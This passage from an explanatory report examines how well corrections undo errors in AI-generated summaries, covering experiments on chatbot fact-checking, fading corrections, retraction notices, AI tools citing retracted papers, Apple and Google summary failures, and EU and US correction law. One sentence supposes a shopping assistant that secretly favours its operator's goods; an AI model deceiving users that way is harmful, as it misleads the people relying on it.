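Conversations with an AI might also teach people to spot errors for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this over four weeks with adults from the United States and Britain. Of the 105 people recruited, 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

The sessions took place in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot running GPT-4o for up to nine rounds and judged the item again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

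People who had started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations with the chatbot, and accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and the whole decline came from fake items.

The paper suggests that AI help may erode people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term, which goes further than its data. Accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, and chance could explain this. People may have been tired after four long conversations, or still in the habit of waiting for the chatbot's answer. Without a group that did the same tasks with no AI, the study can't separate these explanations from a real loss of skill. It does show that a month of correct answers didn't make people noticeably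 better at finding correct answers themselves.

Rani and colleagues found that guiding questions from chatbots were associated with better unaided detection of fakes, and they suggest designing chatbots to ask such questions. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested much the same idea in the United States, India and Singapore in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*. Their chatbot led people through five steps to check a genuine photograph with a false caption, and gave its verdict only at the end. Other participants received a written explanation, links to sources or no correction.

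The chatbot immediately improved people's ability to tell true from false items by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small gain. A week later, the researchers detected no remaining gain among the 2,142 people they could follow up. They argue that the chatbot group declined more than the others because conversation encourages trust instead of learning, but the evidence for this larger decline is weak (p = .09).

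The paper also describes its procedure inconsistently. According to one passage, the control group learned which captions were false only after the retest, but according to another, everyone received the correct captions at the end of each session. If the second version is right, the control group had also received corrections before the retest, and the chatbot's advantage may have disappeared because the control group caught up.

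### How a correction can fade faster than the claim

People forget both a claim and its correction, and what they believe later depends on which they forget faster. The table returns to the invented example in which people rate, from 1 to 7, whether the paint factory should pay. The two later rows show alternative outcomes.

| Time of test | Never saw the distortion (B) | Uncorrected (U) | Corrected (C) | Retained share |
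|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the correction | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 25% |
| Later, if the claim barely fades | 3 | 4.6 | 3.85 | 53% |
| Later, if both fade a lot | 3 | 3.8 | 3.35 | 44% |

In both later cases, the correction has lost a larger share of its effect than the claim has, so the retained share rises. But corrected readers turn against the factory again only in the middle row. In the bottom row they are closer to the baseline than before, because the summary has lost most of its influence, much as the damage from the political deepfakes mostly faded within five days. The retained share can therefore rise even while the summary's remaining effect on corrected readers shrinks.

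Psychologists call the pattern in the middle row a sleeper effect, in which a message that people at first discount gains influence over time. Carl Hovland and colleagues first noticed it during the Second World War, when an army propaganda film shifted American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers first thought that the soldiers had forgotten why they distrusted the film. Later work suggested that people can still remember such a reason if asked, but no longer connect it with the message.

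Many attempts to replicate the sleeper effect failed, and by the 1970s some psychologists wanted to abandon it. Others replied that it should appear only when the message is persuasive, the reason for doubt strongly suppresses its influence at first, and the doubt fades while the message still has some influence. The effect did appear in experiments that met these conditions. In a series of 17 experiments, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found it mostly when the reason for doubt came after the message, and Kumkale and Albarracín found the same in a 2004 meta-analysis.

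A correction always comes after the message, so a persuasive summary followed by a strong but forgettable correction would meet the conditions fairly well. A warning shown before the summary should be safer, but it may not prevent the effect. When Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) added warnings to fake headlines, belief had risen again two weeks later even among people who saw the warning first, though it rose less than when the warning and headline appeared together.

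### Corrections tested after a week or a month

The most detailed evidence comes from the main experiments by Wahlheim and colleagues, who retested 351 Americans after a week and another 369 after a month. Participants rated the accuracy of 24 true and 24 false headlines from 1 to 4, then saw corrections to 18 of the false ones. Some corrections repeated the false detail with a label, some gave only the true detail, and some showed the false detail followed by the true one. Participants rated the headlines again right after the corrections and at the retest, and each time said how sure they were that a correction had appeared.

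Every correction format lowered belief immediately, but belief had partly recovered by the retest. After a month, people still believed corrected headlines less than uncorrected false ones. Corrections that gave both the false and the true detail lasted best. Labelling only the false detail worked just as well at first, but after a month it had no detectable advantage over giving only the true one. Corrections with both details also stayed on screen for 16 seconds instead of 8, which may account for some of their success.

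Whether belief returned depended heavily on whether people remembered the correction. When people were certain at both tests that they had seen a correction, belief stayed low. When they were certain at first but not a month later, belief returned to about where it had started.

This fits the retrieval account of continued influence better than the one-hour experiments did, but the causation could partly run the other way. Someone who finds a headline convincing a month later may conclude that nobody corrected it. The researchers could not randomly assign people to forget the correction.

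Other studies also find that corrections weaken over time. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* cites five earlier papers with this result. In *You don’t have to tell a story!*, average scores on a memory test fell from 81% to 62% after a delay, and the corrections lost some of their effect. In *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues (2024) waited one to three days and compared headlines that people had seen once or three times before the correction. Repetition helped people remember that a correction had appeared, but it led to more errors when they forgot. Repeating a false claim in several AI summaries could have the same mixed effect. Older adults remembered corrections less well than younger adults.

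The effects of a correction don't always fade, at least over short periods. In *Debriefing works*, the average truthfulness rating of the fabricated stories had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 by the follow-up. A detailed debriefing is probably harder to forget than one label among dozens. The effects of ordinary fact-checks also vary in how long they last. Jaidka and colleagues cite a four-country study in which the benefits were still detectable after two weeks, and a COVID-19 study in which they disappeared within weeks.

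### Accepting a correction and remembering it

A correction can fail because the reader doesn't believe it or because the reader later forgets it. One reader of the note about the waterworks doesn't believe it, because the factory has a bad reputation or the author is an AI. Another believes it but forgets it, and signs a petition against the factory six weeks later. The first reader needs better evidence and the second a reminder, even though both would answer a question about the factory the same way by then.

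Most experiments on AI corrections test only whether people accept a correction. Amaddio and colleagues, DeVerna and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Sen and Lee all asked their final questions in the same session as the correction, when hardly anyone could have forgotten it.

The two experiments with a delay seem to have mainly tested people's skill at judging new items. Rani and colleagues also showed people two items from the previous session, which could have revealed whether the corrections had lasted, but analysed only the items people had never seen. Most of the items in the retest by Jaidka and colleagues were apparently new too. When they analysed the repeated items separately, the results differed by country. In the United States, all three correction groups did better on these items than the control group, while in Singapore the chatbot group did worse.

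The best sign that an AI's correction can last comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues. Rani and colleagues report that conversations with a chatbot in this experiment reduced belief by 22%, and they call the reduction durable. The chatbot answered each person's own arguments with specific facts, and the effect disappeared when it had to persuade without facts. Jaidka and colleagues describe the durability of conversational AI corrections as untested, which is hard to reconcile with this result. But such a conversation takes far more effort than reading a notice, and people who have defended a belief at length may remember losing the argument.

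To find out whether readers forget a correction or don't accept it, researchers could bring corrected readers back after a month and show half of them the correction again just before asking about the factory. If the reminder restored the correction's original benefit, forgetting was the main problem. If belief in the distorted claim stayed high despite the reminder, readers had either never accepted the correction or had since found reasons to reject it.

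## What checking summaries after the fact can repair

In experiments on corrections, researchers know exactly what was wrong and can show the correction to everyone who read the error. Companies that run AI summarisers have neither advantage. If they rely on post-hoc oversight, which means finding and correcting faulty summaries after people have read them, they have to detect the error, trace and notify the readers, give them a correction that works, and find any copies of the summary.

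### From a complaint to a correction

Suppose the waterworks summary appears above search results, and the operator generates a new version for each person and saves none of them. The paint factory complains that the summary described a chemical leak that never happened. An engineer repeats the search and gets a version that correctly gives the heat as the cause.

This doesn't prove the factory wrong, because the same question can produce different answers. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free AI tools every question twice. The two answers got different ratings for correctness on about 3% of questions with ChatGPT 4 and 25% with Consensus, a tool for researchers. Without stored copies, the operator depends on readers who notice an error and take a screenshot, and few readers will notice an omission or a slant.

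An operator that does store its summaries can have another model compare them with their sources, but it shouldn't ask the model to rely on memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models failed to recognise 82% to 88% of them as retracted, and falsely claimed retraction in only about 0.1% of their answers about other papers. But when Thelwall asked whether papers contained clear errors in their methods, all three models reported errors in most papers, and one did so for nearly every paper. Depending on the question, a checker can miss most of the real problems or raise so many false alarms that the real problems are hard to find.

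Tracing readers is even harder, because a search company may know which signed-in users searched for the waterworks but not which version of the summary they saw or whether they read it. If the phone generates the summary, the company may have no record at all. Storing every summary with the reader's name would solve this, but it would create a permanent file of what people asked about their health, money and relationships. Storing them for only a few weeks would be a compromise, although some errors take longer to discover.

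Notices also have to match the version each person read. Someone whose version never mentioned a leak would be puzzled by a correction about one. People who searched without signing in can't be notified, because there is no address for them.

### A simple model of reach

The effect of a correction on the whole audience depends on how many affected readers see it and how well it works on them:

share of influence removed = reach × (1 − R)

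Reach is the share of affected readers who read the correction, and R is the share of the distortion's influence that remains among those readers. If an operator can identify 70% of affected readers, delivers a notice to 85% of those, and half of the recipients read it, reach is 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.50, or about 30%. If R is 57%, the estimate from the tax-cut article, the correction removes 0.30 × (1 − 0.57), or about 13%, of the distortion's total influence and leaves about 87%.

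The table shows the share removed for other values.

| Reach | R = 20% | R = 57% | R = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| 60% | 48% | 26% | 12% |
| 90% | 72% | 39% | 18% |

If a correction reaches 30% of readers, even a perfect one would leave 70% of the influence in place. The 57% estimate is also rough, with a 95% interval of 28% to 87%, so a correction reaching 30% of readers could remove between 4% and 22% of the influence.

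The model assumes that the distortion influenced readers who see the correction as much as the others. But people who open a notice about the waterworks may care more about it, and may have formed stronger opinions. The model also assumes that corrected readers don't pass the correction on, that nobody new reads the faulty version, and that R stays constant, although corrections often fade. It leaves out what people did before the notice arrived. A reader who already signed a petition against the factory may change their mind without withdrawing their signature.

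The calculation covers only errors that the operator has found. If the operator detects half of its distortions, and those are typical of the rest, the 13% falls to about 6% of the total.

### How far a retraction reaches

Nobody has published figures on how many readers see corrections to AI summaries. The best records come from science, where journals publish retraction notices and papers list the work they cite, although a citation doesn't measure belief. Scientists have stronger reasons to check their sources than someone glancing at a news digest, so if they often miss retraction notices, casual readers will probably miss corrections too.

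In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The notices may have reached a larger share of scientists, because those who learn of a retraction will often stop citing the paper and so not be counted.

Studies disagree about how much retraction reduces citations. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) cites an estimate that retracted papers receive about 60% fewer citations than papers that haven't been retracted. But a 2026 analysis looked at 172 papers by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi and found little evidence that any kind of editorial notice affected citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*. Journals had retracted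 only 23 of those papers, so the analysis is weaker evidence about retractions than about milder notices. The notices also came about five years after publication on average, when citations were already at or past their peak.

The most prominent papers may be easier to correct. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a finding that highly cited papers lose more citations after retraction. Even so, a few can still draw many citations. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, followed a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that 53% had at least one citation a year or more after retraction. A single paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations, while the median paper received one. If errors in AI summaries are similarly concentrated, an operator could accomplish a lot by correcting only the most widely read ones.

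In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested the effect of personal notices in a randomised trial of about 16,000 retracted papers. In early 2024, their system sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in one group, and none about papers in the other group. From May 2024 to May 2025, the two groups received new citations at almost the same rate.

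The emails may have gone to the wrong people. Authors who have already cited a paper are only some of those who might cite it next, and many recipients had probably stopped working on the subject. The trial also didn't measure what the recipients believed, so some may have stopped trusting the paper without any effect on its citations.

Its survey is more informative about reach. Of the 15,667 authors who answered, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions the email told them about, so about 19% already knew of at least one. If an ordinary notice about an AI summary reached 19% of its readers and R was 57%, the notice would remove about 8% of the distortion's influence. The survey is weak evidence for this figure, because only about 6% of the emails got a response, and authors who already knew may have been less inclined to reply.

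A smaller trial notified people who could correct the affected publications. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues identified 88 reviews and medical guidelines that relied on retracted trials. They judged that removing those trials would probably change the findings of 45. The team emailed 86 publications' authors up to three times, and sometimes the journal editors as well. Just over half replied, but a year later only 9 publications had been corrected. Writing to three authors instead of one brought more replies but no more corrections.

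### Copies that outlast the correction

Reviews and guidelines act as copies of a paper because they carry its findings to people who never read it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted medical trials into 847 systematic reviews. When they repeated the reviews' calculations without those trials, the statistical significance of the result changed in 16.0% of cases and the direction of the effect in 8.4%. Most calculations were robust, but 68 reviews had seriously distorted conclusions, and 157 guideline documents used those reviews. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that just 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

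Researchers can trace these copies because scientists cite their sources. They can also trace copies on Wikipedia, which keeps old versions of its pages. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) searched those versions to find when each retracted paper first appeared. But if someone pastes the waterworks summary into an email or a neighbourhood forum, the copy may have no link back to the operator and no record of the change.

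AI systems also repeat errors when they answer questions from old or uncorrected material. Labenbacher and colleagues tested AI tools on 15 retracted papers. In overviews of a topic, each tool included between 2 and 8 of these papers without mentioning the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best overall, but it handled only 8 papers correctly in every task. The three tools designed for research didn't do so for any paper.

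The results vary with the question and the tool. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was the best at identifying the paper behind the question, so DeepSeek's low figure may reflect a failure to find the papers rather than caution. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tried a single well-publicised retracted paper, and several tools flagged it.

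These tools have since changed, and some companies have responded to the problem. MIT Technology Review found in 2025 that Consensus had used 18 of 21 retracted papers without a warning. The article, copied in the AI Incident Database, reports that the company has started using retraction data.

The training data may be harder to clean. Gracia estimated that one public collection of scientific papers for training language models contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. As an example of the possible result, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a small open model confidently repeating an invalidated scientific claim.

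However, AI models can make good use of a correction when they receive one. Gracia showed five models pairs of passages from EU laws, one with an error and one with the official correction, and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each passage carried a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but an operator can supply them. If the newspaper or the summariser attached a dated correction to the waterworks story, another AI system could pick it up without anyone having to trace its users.

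### Errors that return as reports of what others say

An error can keep circulating even when a correction is available. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated a small community in which language models wrote articles from conflicting accounts of 12 facts. No people read the articles, so the experiment did not measure what readers believe.

Four models each ran the process for five rounds. From the third round on, one version of the community gave the writers the previous round's articles, while the other gave them outside material of the same length. In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles with recycling and 85 of 96 without it, a difference of 7.29 percentage points. But fewer articles endorsed the claim with recycling (14) than without it (22), a difference of 8.33 points.

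Recycling seems to have turned some errors into reports of what other people believed. In the waterworks case, a model might write that some accounts blame a chemical leak while others blame the heat. A checker looking for false statements could approve this sentence because such accounts exist. The sentence would still pass the claim about the leak on to readers and to the next model.

Liu also tested whether removing the false detail from the earlier articles would stop it from returning. In one case, most of the material wrongly placed a NASA briefing in Houston. After an edit replaced "in Houston" with "in one location" in an earlier article, a model still wrote a new article placing the briefing in Houston, because its other sources did. Across the main set of facts, the edits made little difference. In a repeat of the test, the false claim appeared without being rejected in 36 of 48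 articles, whether or not the earlier articles were edited.

The simulation's regular supply contained three false accounts for every correct one, which made errors unusually hard to escape. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often errors return on the real web. But it suggests that correcting a single faulty summary will achieve little if many other pages still repeat the claim.

### What companies did when summaries failed

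In December 2024, an Apple notification summary falsely told some iPhone users that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The alert appeared to come from the BBC. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the broadcaster complained that month, but Apple didn't respond until January. Apple first promised to make the AI's role clearer, then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. An Apple spokesperson said, "We are working on improvements". The article mentions no correction from Apple to the people who received the false alert.

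Apple may not have known who saw the error. Willison (2024), a software developer, understood that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone. But even without a list of those readers, Apple could have shown a correction on every phone with the feature switched on. The BBC could also have sent one to users of its news app, since it had sent the original headline.

Apple restored news summaries in a test version of its software in July 2025. AppleInsider reported that people who switched them on saw a warning in red that summaries might change a headline's meaning. The test version also let people report concerns about a summary, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. These reports could be more useful than the warning, because they can give the company a record of errors it would otherwise never see.

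Google took a narrower approach in January 2026 by removing its overviews from some health searches, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. The Guardian had found that the overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these depend on factors such as age and sex, so a seriously ill person might think their results were healthy. At first, slightly reworded searches still produced overviews. Storyboard18 reports that checks several hours later found none for those searches, although people could still ask Google's AI Mode the same questions.

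The reports on Google's response don't mention any attempt to contact people who had already read the advice. Those people wouldn't learn of its removal unless they happened to see the news coverage, and someone who concluded from an overview that their liver was fine had no particular reason to search again. Yet withdrawal is still a common response. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes companies pulling AI features within days of release in a single week that summer.

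### Duties to disclose, notify and correct

The EU's AI Act deals with misleading content mainly through transparency. Providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious, and mark generated content so that machines can detect it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, a rule that Clark and Lewandowsky cite as a reason for testing whether warnings work. A similar rule covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It is debatable whether a search overview written for one reader counts as published.

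People must receive these disclosures about where a text came from by the time they first see it. The rules don't require the operator to contact them later if the text turns out to be wrong.

The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and policing. A provider that finds its system breaks the rules must fix, withdraw or disable it and inform the organisations that use it. This is closer to a product recall, but the duty to inform doesn't extend to everyone who has read the system's output. The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. An ordinary news digest or search overview would probably fall outside them anyway.

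European data protection law comes closer to imposing a duty to notify. A person can demand the correction of false personal data, and the company must then inform each recipient unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that kept no record of its readers could easily invoke that exception, and it isn't settled whether readers of an AI summary count as recipients. The paint factory couldn't use this right anyway, because the law protects only people.

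Corrective advertising, a remedy in American law, offers a different model. In the 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the maker of Listerine to correct its long-running claim that the mouthwash helped prevent colds. The company had to include the correction in its next $10 million or so of advertising, about what it had been spending in a year. An appeals court upheld most of the order in 1977.

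The Commission required the company to pay for a correction that reached a similar audience through similar channels, so it didn't need to know who had seen the old advertisements. A search company could do the same by placing a correction above the results for anyone who looked up the waterworks over the following month. Some of these people would never have read the faulty summary, but most would at least be interested in the subject.

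Court-ordered corrections come too late for most news, though. In 2006, a federal judge ordered American tobacco companies to publish corrective statements about smoking, but appeals delayed the newspaper and television campaign until 2017. Such orders also target companies that deceived the public about their products, so they would suit a shopping assistant that secretly favoured its operator's goods better than an accidental mistake about dead fish.

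### Preventing errors or correcting them

Preventing a distortion from reaching readers removes the need to correct it. If correcting distortions removes 13% of their influence, an operator could achieve the same reduction by preventing only about one in eight, assuming all are equally influential. The operator could also combine the two approaches. If better testing halved the distortions and the operator corrected the rest with the same success, about 44% of the original influence would remain (0.50 × 0.87).

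Testing before release works well for errors that a model makes repeatedly, such as leaving out the conditions on a medical test result. It can't cover every summary the system later writes for individual users, and average scores can hide rare errors. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems by the share of their supporting citations that don't rely on a retracted paper without warning. A system without safeguards could often score about 99.8% because retracted papers are rare. A useful test would need many questions on which such a system is likely to fail.

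Testing is also little help against deliberate slant. An operator that wants its summaries to favour a product will not treat the bias as a fault, so an outside group would have to run the tests.

Links to sources let readers check for themselves, but many won't click them. A summariser could instead show the decisive passage beside its claim, so a reader of the waterworks summary would see the biologist's explanation without leaving the page. It could also put the source material first, since the AI summaries in *First Impressions* had less influence on people who had already read the reviews.

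Extra information does not always protect readers. The same paper describes earlier work by Govers and colleagues, in which AI summaries made polarised social media discussions look balanced. When the researchers showed how many commenters agreed with each other, people became more likely to follow the majority.

Asking readers to stop and check takes time, even when the summary is accurate. Suppose that one summary in 20 contains a distortion that matters and that checking each summary takes 20 seconds. Readers would spend 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, for each distortion they caught, even if they never missed one. That time is well spent before changing the dose of a medicine but not before choosing a film, so it makes sense to ask readers to check only where a mistake would have serious consequences.

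Warnings also weaken the effect of true evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning removed about 28% of the genuine confession's effect.

Corrections can also be wrong. If 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious distortion, an automatic checker might catch 40 of them but also flag 5% of the 950 sound ones, or about 48. If the operator sent a correction for every flagged summary, more than half of the corrections would be wrong. Many readers would probably believe the wrong ones, as in the headline experiment with GPT-5.1, so the corrections might do more damage than the distortions. A person could review the 88 flagged summaries before any correction went out, which is far less work than reviewing all 1,000.

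Prevention deserves most of the effort because correction fails for so many readers. But some errors will get through, and the operator can use the resulting complaints and corrections to find out what its tests missed. A correction that reaches few readers can also be worth issuing when the stakes are high. If 10,000 people read a summary that stated the wrong dose of a medicine, a notice that reached 3,000 of them could prevent serious harm.
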